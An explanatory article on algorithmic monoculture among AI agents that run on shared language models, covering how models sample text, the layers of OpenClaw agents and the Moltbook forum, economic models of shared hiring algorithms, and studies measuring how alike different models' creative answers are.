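# Shared language models and algorithmic monoculture in populations of AI agents

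## What does it mean for AI agents to share a model?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. The program sends text to the model, treats the reply as an instruction, such as to search a website, run a command or write a message, and then repeats the process. Many agents with different names, owners and jobs run on the same model, because few companies can afford to build a leading one. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture, borrowed from farming, for situations in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones.

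Sharing a model matters mainly because people treat agreement as evidence. If ten builders who have never met all recommend the same repair, the homeowner has good reason to believe them. When the ten advisers are copies of one model, the tenth recommendation adds much less, and if the first is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same way. Sharing a model doesn't make agents identical, though, and how similar they are depends on how the model produces text and on what else goes into each agent.

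### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a text, called the prompt, and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over blue, green, red and many less likely colours after "My favourite colour is". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs the function again on the longer text, repeating the process a few hundred times to produce a forum post.

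The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over the model's possible answers. Two runs on the same prompt sample from the same distribution but can produce different answers.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a question has three possible one-word answers, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. These become roughly 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21 at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature makes the model give its most likely answer less often, but doesn't change which answer is most likely.

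The parameters come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token in a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet been trained to be helpful. It may follow a question with three more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example instructions and answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for output that scores well, such as a program that passes its tests, and developers often use it for preference training too. The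 developer then serves the finished parameters to every customer, so every copy has the habits the model picked up in training.

The term "base model" causes confusion because people who build agents often use it for whatever model is under the persona, and that model has nearly always been post-trained. Here, "base model" means only the product of pretraining, and "underlying model" means the model an agent runs on.

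### The layers of an agent

The software around a model gives it a name, a record of past events and a way to send email. OpenClaw is a convenient example of such software because its files are public and many of the agents researchers have studied run on it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open-source framework that runs continuously on a user's own machine, connects to messaging platforms and carries out tasks by itself. OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new installations a week when the project moved to a non-profit foundation.

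Each OpenClaw agent has a folder of plain text files that its owner can edit. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software copies several of these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any message, at the start of a session. One of them, the persona file SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, tone and limits. Others contain operating rules, notes on tools and a description of the owner. The model is a separate setting, written as a provider's name followed by a model's name, and the owner can change it without editing these files.

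| Layer | In an OpenClaw agent | Which agents may have it in common |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | A line in the configuration | All whose owners chose that model |
| Persona file | SOUL.md | All whose owners kept the default text |
| Operating rules | AGENTS.md | All whose owners kept the default text |
| Platform instructions | Files from the website the agent uses | Every agent that installed them |
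| Memory | Daily logs and a long-term file | Usually none, though agents that read the same posts may store similar notes |
| Tools | Reading, writing and editing files, running commands, added skills | Nearly all, for the built-in ones |

Every layer in the table except the model and the tools reaches the model as text in the prompt. A persona file changes the model's input, and therefore its distribution over answers, but not its parameters. The same function computes the distribution for the pirate, the accountant and the poet, so two agents with very different manners may still favor the same answer to a question that their personas don't address.

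Memory is the layer most likely to make agents differ, since it comes from each agent's own history, but it doesn't always reach the prompt. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends reading today's and yesterday's logs when a session starts, and it reserves the long-term memory file for the main private session. An agent in a group chat therefore has less of its own history in its prompt.

The persona layer can make agents more alike, although its name suggests the opposite. If an owner supplies no SOUL.md, OpenClaw's setup command creates one from a template, and all owners who leave it unchanged have agents with the same character. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also tells the agent to have opinions and to update the file as it finds out who it is. The default operating rules in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* include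 the line "You wake up fresh each session." If a thousand agents muse in public about waking without memories, readers can't tell from the posts alone whether the theme comes from their model's training or from a file they all received at installation.

### Moltbook

Much of the evidence about how agents behave outside controlled experiments comes from Moltbook, a forum that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. It has topic communities, threaded comments and votes like Reddit, but it reserves posting for AI agents, and humans can only watch. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, report more than 2.6 million registered agents by February 12. Far fewer had posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 121,000 who did so in the forum's first 40 days. To join, an owner points an agent at a skill file, a public page of instructions that the agent can carry out.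 The agent registers itself, and the owner confirms by email and with a post on X. The agent then visits on a schedule and reads, comments and posts without approval for each action. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying the forum and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

The schedule deserves a closer look, because it is a layer that the whole forum has in common. OpenClaw wakes each agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist, a mechanism it calls the heartbeat. Moltbook's skill file has the agent add an item to that checklist: fetch a file named heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced an early version of the skill file, which set the interval at four hours or more. The version that Zerhoudi and colleagues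 quote sets it at 30 minutes. Whoever edits the file on the server changes the instructions of every participating agent at its next visit, whatever model the agent runs on. (OpenClaw has since replaced its own checklist file with ordinary scheduled jobs, though OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* still gives 30 minutes as the usual interval for the default check.)

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's conduct on the forum as the joint product of the underlying model, the platform's skill files and the owner's prompt, and notes that the agents differ in all three. The paper's data, from a public crawl of the forum, don't include the model or the prompt behind a post. An outsider who notices that two agents sound alike usually can't look up whether they run on the same model.

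### Degrees of sharing

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on the forum Moltbook for a week. All the agents had the same heartbeat file, while the persona file, the operating rules and the model were varied in separate groups. Nine of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. These nine are copies in the strict sense that one set of parameters computes every word they write. If two of them receive the same prompt at the same temperature, they have the same distribution over answers, apart from small numerical differences in how servers do the arithmetic.

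Two other agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic. Models in one family have different parameters, but a developer tends to reuse training text, examples and grading methods from one model to the next, and sometimes trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Models in the same family therefore probably behave similarly, but the degree of similarity has to be measured.

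The remaining agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. These models come from different companies but may not be independent. Laboratories train on much of the same public text and use similar post-training methods, and one company's model may learn from web pages that contain text written by another's. A population of agents can therefore approach monoculture even if no two of them run on the same model.

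### Common cause and social influence

Suppose two pupils hand in essays with the same wrong date for a battle. One may have copied from the other, or both may have used a textbook with a misprint, which could happen even if they had never met. The teacher can't tell which from the essays alone. Having the pupils write in separate rooms would help, because they couldn't copy from each other but could still repeat the misprint.

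Two pupils may give the same answer because they used the same textbook, which is a common cause, or because one copied the other, which is social influence. Agents may likewise be alike without any contact because they share an underlying model, a default persona file or a platform's checklist. Social influence occurs when one agent changes its answer because of what another wrote. This requires a channel, such as a forum, where the posts an agent reads become part of its prompt.

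Agents may repeat a false claim because they read it in one another's posts, because they run on one model that favours it, or both. The two causes call for different remedies. Hiding the posts until each agent has answered should reduce repetition that comes from reading them, but only a change in the model or the prompts will reduce repetition that comes from the shared model. Before anyone can conclude from similar posts that agents on a forum persuaded one another, they need to know how similar the posts would have been without any conversation.

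### Calculating the agreement rate

For questions with a fixed list of answers, that amount is easy to calculate as the agreement rate, the probability that two agents answering independently give the same answer. The agent from before gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Two copies of it both say A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both say B or both say C with probability 0.01 each, so they agree 66% of the time. In general, the agreement rate of two copies is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σpᵢ². With three possible answers, it can't fall below one third, which is the rate for a model with no preference among them.

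A different model might assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the same answers. It would agree with the first model at a rate of Σpᵢqᵢ, the sum of the products, which is 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01, or 59%. Replacing one of the two copies with another laboratory's model therefore lowers agreement by only seven percentage points. The drop is small because both models favour the same answer, and matches on that answer account for 56 of the 59 percentage points.

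Two copies of the second model agree only 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), which is less often than the second model agrees with the first. An agreement rate, whether high or moderate, therefore doesn't prove whether two agents share a model. However, the agreement rate between two models can never exceed the average of the rates at which each agrees with itself, here 60%. It falls short of that average by exactly half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities, ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², so the shortfall is tiny when the two distributions are close.

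In the formula, p and q can also be one model's distributions under two persona files. A persona that changes an agent's probabilities from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 makes it differ from a copy without the persona exactly as much as the change of model did. Temperature also changes the distribution, so the first model's copies agree about 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 43% at 2.

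The effect looks stronger in a crowd than in the pairwise figure. If a thousand copies answer separately, about 800 will say A. Someone reading the replies would see a near-consensus and might well look for the argument that produced it.

Social influence can raise the agreement rate without changing the overall distribution of answers. If the second of two copies repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, their agreement rate rises from 66% to 83%. Across many such pairs, the answers still divide 80%, 10% and 10%, so counting how many agents gave each answer would not reveal the copying. The agreement rate reveals it only to someone who already knows that isolated copies agree 66% of the time, because two isolated copies of a model with more concentrated answer probabilities (0.91, 0.045 and 0.045) also agree 83% of the time.

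Here the 66% is the null, or baseline, which is the amount of similarity to expect if the effect under study were absent. A researcher can estimate it by running the same model on the same prompt many times without showing it any other agent's posts. This is hard to do for an open forum, where the models and prompts are mostly hidden. Free text is also hard to compare, because two 200-word posts almost never match exactly even when they make the same point, so the researcher has to measure closeness of meaning instead of counting identical answers.

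## What does the theory of algorithmic monoculture predict?

The agreement rate measures how often two agents match, but not whether matching does any harm. Researchers worked on that question well before agents ran on language models, mostly by studying firms that share a hiring tool.

In farming, one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, applied this idea to computer security, where the fear was that one flaw in a popular program would expose every machine running it. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, thought this view was too simple. They argued that running the same program everywhere is a sensible defence if software automatically varies each copy, since an attack that works on one copy may then fail on another.

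In machine learning, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) used the term "monoculture" for a single shared algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to algorithms built from shared parts, such as the same training data. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock, and even when it is more accurate than anything it replaces. This differs from the farming comparison, which suggests that a monoculture does well until a shock arrives.

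### Two firms and one algorithm

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm instead chooses between two rankings, both of which contain random errors. One comes from its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of everyone else's. The other comes from a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same list to every firm that buys it. A firm picked at random hires the top candidate on its list, and then the other firm hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list. Social welfare is the total value of the two hires.

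Kleinberg and Raghavan model ranking errors in several ways, and the Mallows model is the simplest to calculate with. It divides the probability of a ranking by a fixed number, φ, for every pair of candidates in the wrong order, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. For example, if candidate A is worth 100, B is worth 50 and C is worth nothing, and human evaluators have a φ of 2, then out of every 21 rankings, on average 8 are the correct ABC, 4 each are ACB and BAC, 2 each are BCA and CAB, and 1 is CBA. A comes first in 12 of the 21, or 57%.

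Suppose both firms use one such list. The firm that hires second gets the candidate in second place, who is worth 50 on average. If it instead uses its own list, equally unreliable but independent, its hire is worth 52.7 on average. The extra 2.7 comes entirely from cases where the two lists rank different candidates first. They rank the same candidate first 3 times in 7, and the second firm then hires the second candidate on its own list, who is no better on average than the second candidate on the other firm's. The other 4 times in 7, its first choice is still available and is worth 60.7 on average, compared with 56.0 for a candidate in second place. The independent list also lowers the chance that both firms miss A from 14.3% to 11.6%.

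Now suppose the algorithm is slightly better than a person, with a φ of 2.15, so it puts A first 59% of the time. Each firm is equally likely to hire first or second, and the average value of its hire is as follows.

| | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

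Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore buy it and get 61.7 each, although they would have got 62.1 each if it did not exist. This happens because each firm ignores how its choice affects its rival. When one firm already uses the algorithm, the other gains only about 0.1 by adopting it too, but lowers the first firm's result by almost 2. The combined total would be highest, at 125.1, if one firm used the algorithm and the other kept its evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

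### How general is the harm?

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off. The first condition is that a ranking's top candidate is worth more on average than its second, even when an independent, equally accurate ranking puts someone else first (60.7 against 56.0 in the example). The second condition is that the firm hiring later does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since that rival leaves better candidates behind.

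The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates when the errors come from adding normal (bell-shaped) or Laplace (sharply peaked) random noise to each candidate's value. With 15 candidates, though, Laplace noise can violate the condition about disagreement, and a firm may then do better using its rival's list than an equally accurate one of its own. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, the second firm does equally well with its rival's list or a separate one of the same accuracy. Whether sharing an algorithm will hurt therefore depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as on its accuracy.

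The harm can also be small. In one case with normally distributed noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan put the loss at about 4%. In the example above, harm occurs only when the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival has bought the algorithm prefers to keep its own evaluator. Above the range, the algorithm is good enough that both firms gain.

Earlier work left open how much firms could lose by choosing selfishly. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed that they still get at least half of the best total they could have reached, for any number of firms and any number of sources of advice. The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones. If rivals who hired earlier have taken at least half the value of the ideal hires, that value is already in the actual total. Otherwise, more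 than half of it is still available to firms that switch to their ideal source, and since no firm can gain by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

The guarantee requires that no candidate have negative value and, roughly, that every source be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source breaks the second requirement badly enough, the loss has no limit. A language model could break it if a bias from training made the model consistently prefer the worse of two options.

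### Measuring joint failure

Kleinberg and Raghavan count what firms lose. Bommasani and colleagues look at the applicant, who may meet the same mistake everywhere. Their measure of outcome homogenization is the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person, divided by the rate one would expect if their failures were independent:

H = P(all k fail the person) ÷ (P(firm 1 fails) × … × P(firm k fails))

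If three firms each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of applicants, or 1 in 1,000. If the true figure is 20 in 1,000, H is 20. If the firms always wrongly reject the same people, the figure is 100 in 1,000 and H is 100, the highest it can be at that error rate. The maximum is much lower at higher error rates. If each firm wrongly rejects half of its applicants, H can't exceed 4, however alike the firms are. Comparing H between systems with very different error rates is therefore risky.

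A high ratio doesn't prove that the firms share anything, either. Suppose one applicant in ten has a misleading record, and each firm wrongly rejects 55% of these people but only 5% of everyone else. Each firm still makes mistakes 10% of the time, but three firms with nothing in common except the applicants will jointly reject about 17 in 1,000, so H is about 17. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on the researcher's choice of null, or baseline. Allowing for some cases being harder than others changes the null, and how hard a case looks depends on which models and cases the researcher includes.

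Bommasani and colleagues compared groups of models that faced the same cases but shared more or less of what went into building them. One set of experiments used American census records and German credit records. For each person in the census data, separate models predicted whether the person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A joint failure meant that all the predictions for a person were wrong. In one arm, the models trained on the same people's records, and in the other, each model trained on different people from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models more homogeneous, as measured by H, but their error rates stayed almost identical, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference. In some runs, however, the models with separate records were just as homogeneous or more so.

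The researchers then tested shared foundation models, with mixed results. Developers adapt these large models, trained on broad data, to particular tasks. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, either from scratch or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web. They expected more shared failures among the classifiers built from CLIP, but found more among those trained from scratch. They guessed that the scratch models had learned quirks of the small celebrity collection, and that CLIP's broader training helped the other classifiers avoid this.

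The method of adaptation also mattered. Probing leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top of it, while fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters. Probing produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning, both for the photographs and for a set of text tasks built on the language model RoBERTa. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, produced failures about as homogeneous as fine-tuning did. The share of parameters that models have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together. The models tested were also small classifiers for narrow tasks, so the results don't show how often two agents built on the same modern model will make the same mistake.

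### Markets with many firms

With only two firms, the benefit of independent judgement is modest, but it can grow as more firms join. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled many firms and many applicants, with preferences on both sides and fewer jobs than applicants. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best. When the firms judge independently, an applicant finds work if at least one firm's estimate is high enough, so the outcome depends on the applicant's highest estimate. With normal noise and very many firms, almost everyone's highest estimate exceeds their true value by nearly the same amount. The errors then stop affecting the order of applicants, and the market hires almost exactly the best people, even though each firm judges poorly. When the firms share one estimate,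 adding more firms doesn't make hiring more accurate.

This result depends on very large errors being rare. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) considers long-tailed noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors. An applicant's highest estimate then reflects one firm's error much more than the applicant's ability. In the limit, hiring becomes random, and a single shared ranking would do better.

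Sharing an algorithm can both help and harm applicants. Peng and Garg point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who misses out but not how many people do. When firms share an algorithm, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, and so can take their first choice. Applying to more firms also brings no advantage, whereas independent judgements favour people who are able to apply widely. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that in small markets, correlated rankings make the outcome more efficient for applicants but may increase inequality if the rankings are more correlated for one group than for another.

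*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) takes the argument about exclusion further with an example in which sharing an algorithm does not change a candidate's chance of ending up jobless. With three equally placed candidates and two firms each hiring one, a shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and candidate C ends up jobless in two. Two independent algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C ends up jobless in 12. The chance is one third either way. Independent algorithms don't lower it because C can miss out without coming last on both lists, for example when one firm ranks A first and the other ranks B first.

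Hedden and Raghavan also argue that sharing an algorithm need not leave firms worse informed. In their simulations, firms could estimate the values of 1,000 candidates only with error. Firms using independent estimates chose better candidates than firms sharing one estimate of the same quality. But firms sharing the average of all the independent estimates did best, because every decision drew on all the firms' information. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that someone must first collect the independent estimates, which may be too expensive to be worth doing.

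### Competition between users of one model

Hiring tools rank options that already exist, whereas language models produce new text. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies competitors who use the same generative model and earn less when their outputs match. Suppose two users can each make one of two products. The first is worth 3, the second is worth 2, and users who make the same product split its value. If both always made the better product, they would share 3. Competition gives each a reason to make the other one sometimes, and in equilibrium each makes the better product with probability 4/5, which raises their expected total to 3.6. The total would be highest, at 3.8, if that probability were 3/5. Competition therefore makes output more varied, but less varied than would be best for the users as a group.

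Neither figure is close to 5, which the users would get if they could agree on who makes which product. Two users who follow the same random rule will sometimes make the same product, however well they choose the rule.

Raghavan tested these ideas with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. The players were six small open language models, and matching answers split the points instead of scoring nothing. The best temperature rose with the number of players, because the benefit of varied answers came to outweigh the extra mistakes. The ranking of the models also changed. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. But when each model played against enough copies of itself, Phi-3.5 scored more per player because it had a wider range of correct answers. A standard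 benchmark would not show this change, because it tests one model at a time.

The theory assumes that users of one model can change how often it gives each answer, but not how the answers rank from most to least likely. Real prompts can change the ranking too, so Raghavan measured how much it varied across 11 prompts at three temperatures each, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. The ranking changed somewhat, but much less than it did between models, and a clustering program given only the differences in ranking grouped all the results correctly by model. Raghavan cautions that these were low-effort variations, and that long examples or personal details in a prompt could have a larger effect.

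### From shared tools to agents

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the vendor produces one ranking and gives it to everybody, but copies of a language model draw their answers separately from the same distribution. If two firms each ask a fresh copy to rank the candidates, errors from the random draw are independent, so these errors don't make sharing a model worse than using separate ones. But errors from the model's biases appear in both rankings. Agents on one model are therefore somewhere between firms with one shared list and firms with separate evaluators, and a lower temperature moves them towards the shared list. Researchers have studied how close they are to it by testing whether many language models make the same mistakes.

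Averaging the answers of a hundred copies of a model removes the random part of their error but leaves the part they share. Hedden and Raghavan's pooled algorithm did well because each estimate contained separate information. Pooling copies of a model can help in a similar way only if their memories, tools or documents have given them different information.

The theory's account of the incentives to adopt a model fits owners better than agents. An owner who picks the best available model for a task, like a firm buying an algorithm, has little reason to consider how the choice affects everyone else. The agent doesn't choose its model, but unlike a hiring tool, it can respond to its situation. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the similarity that agents show by default from the similarity they adopt or avoid when rewarded for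 doing so.

The reassuring results about exclusion depend on scarcity, so they carry over least well to AI agents. Two firms can't hire the same person, so even firms that share a ranking must hire different people. But a thousand agents can all give the same advice or reject the same document. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people where no such limit exists, such as in film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor.

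Hedden and Raghavan's strongest argument against monoculture also comes from a setting without that limit. Customers choose one after another between two restaurants of unknown quality, and each goes to the one with the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, customers who all see the same record may abandon it for good. Customers divided into separate groups, each with its own record, are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan proved that over a long enough period, society identifies the better option more often when customers are divided like this. Agents that choose restaurants, products or software for their users could make the same mistake if they all learn from one shared record.

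Prices and capacity limits can supply some of the missing scarcity. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market in which language-model agents make the decisions and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. On the first day, the agents' consensus was as extreme as the earlier theory would suggest. Whether it lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models the agents used. A forum such as Moltbook has votes but no prices, and any number of agents can post the same thought.

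## Do language models write alike when a question has many good answers?

When agents write free text, such as a slogan or a short story, researchers usually use embedding similarity to estimate how close two answers are in meaning.

### How researchers measure likeness

An embedding model is a program that turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts about related things get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

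cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each text were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

To measure within-model similarity, a researcher gives one model the same prompt many times and averages the similarity score over every pair of answers. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. For between-model similarity, each pair has one answer from each of two models, so fifty answers from each model make 2,500 pairs.

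The average similarity between answers is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose that two answers score 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they don't. An average of 0.8 is halfway between, so it means that half of all pairs share an idea. The model might use two ideas equally often, or it might use one idea 70% of the time and dozens of rarer ones the rest of the time. If answers that share an idea score only 0.85, the same average means that two thirds of pairs share an idea. A researcher can't work out how often a model repeats an idea without knowing what both kinds of pair would score.

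### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this method to real users' questions. They started with 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to pick out those with more than one good answer. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has about 26,000 queries, and more than half are requests for creative writing. The main experiments used 100 queries that people had confirmed were open-ended.

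The researchers tested more than 70 models and discussed 25 in the main text. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Top-p is a common setting that limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Excluding the rarest tokens probably made the answers a little more alike than sampling from the models' full distributions would have.

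For each model and query, the researchers averaged the similarity of the 50 answers, and this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of the closest pairs of models came from different companies. DeepSeek-V3's answers had a similarity of 0.82 with those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a baseline, the researchers paired answers at random from the whole collection and found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

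Some answers even shared exact wording. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The Qwen match is less surprising than the overlap between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, because the two Qwen models come from the same developer.

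The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted all 1,250 answers from the 25 models on a two-dimensional chart and reported just two clusters, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warned in an announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) that such convergence could lead to shared blind spots and correlated errors. The experiment didn't test that, since the queries had no single correct answer.

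### One favourite image and many rare ones

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using new data and some of the original answers, which Jiang's team shared. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about twelve topics, including time. Each model answered 50 times on each topic, which gave 750 answers per topic.

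They found that the flat chart had hidden most of the variation. Reducing each answer's long list of numbers to two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in their own data and 18% to 19% in the original study's data. Three clustering methods, applied to more of the dimensions, nearly always found more than two clusters. But the number ranged from 4 to 52 depending on the method and topic, so these counts are weak evidence of how many ideas the models had.

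As a more direct check, the researchers had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that wrote none of the answers, record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Among answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving.

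The two clusters were therefore a mistake, but correcting it makes the models look more uniform, if anything, because one image used in four out of five answers is less varied than two equally popular images. Much of the variety came from five models that tended to reply with a list of metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

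Time was also an unusually uniform topic, with the highest within-model similarity of the twelve. Separately, Claude Fable 5 labelled each of 100 answers per topic with one core idea. The most common idea accounted for the following shares of answers.

| Topic of the metaphor | Share of answers with the most common idea |
|---|---|
| Change | 72% |
| Time | 68% |
| The Internet | 63% |
| Travel | 42% |
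| Love | 41% |
| Friendship | 36% |
| Ambition | 30% |
| Silence, food, hope, beauty, nature | 23–24% each |

Squaring these shares gives a rough agreement rate. Two answers about time would both use the most common idea in about 46% of cases, compared with about 5% for two answers about nature. The same models wrote both sets of answers, so a single similarity figure for language models would be misleading, because how alike they sound depends heavily on the topic.

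### A stricter baseline

The original baseline compared answers to different prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen levels. Any two people answering the same prompt would write more similar answers than these if they stayed on topic. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a better baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief.

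They measured this in two ways, using the original study's data. In one, a clustering program grouped the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. In the other, Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers to 15 of the prompts by their core idea, without seeing the embeddings. The two methods gave similar results. The table below shows these results and the original figures, all computed with the same embedding model.

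| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same prompt, two different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same prompt, one model | Above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same prompt. Such answers share a subject, much of their vocabulary and a chatbot's manner, and they are about the same length. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, so a score at that level doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. A pair with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

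Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8 under a setting meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the figure for different ideas under the clustering method and 3.1 times the figure under Claude's labels. These ratios might be somewhat higher at ordinary settings, where the original answers were at least as similar.

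A ratio of two or three shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people would. The stricter null contains only pairs with different ideas, so any group that ever repeats an idea will exceed it, whether it consists of models or people. The comparison is also uneven. The 61.2% came from pairs within one model, while the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of 43 models, and most of those must have combined two different models. Part of the excess could therefore come from each model's own style.

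Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar problem with another of the original results. Jiang's team took the 50 most similar answers to each query and found that they came from about eight models on average, which the team saw as evidence that the models were hard to tell apart. The count would be 1 if all 50 answers came from one model and about 22 if the model made no difference. Eight is between the two, and nobody knows what count 25 independent writers would produce.

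The most serious gap was the lack of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that favour the image may be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) instead used an existing collection of human answers. Their average similarity to one another was 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models.

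### Can a different prompt help?

The original paper concluded that developers needed to change how they train models, because most answers were still alike with min-p, a way of drawing tokens that is supposed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one failed method doesn't rule out others, and that the human ratings min-p's inventors collected don't show that it increases variety.

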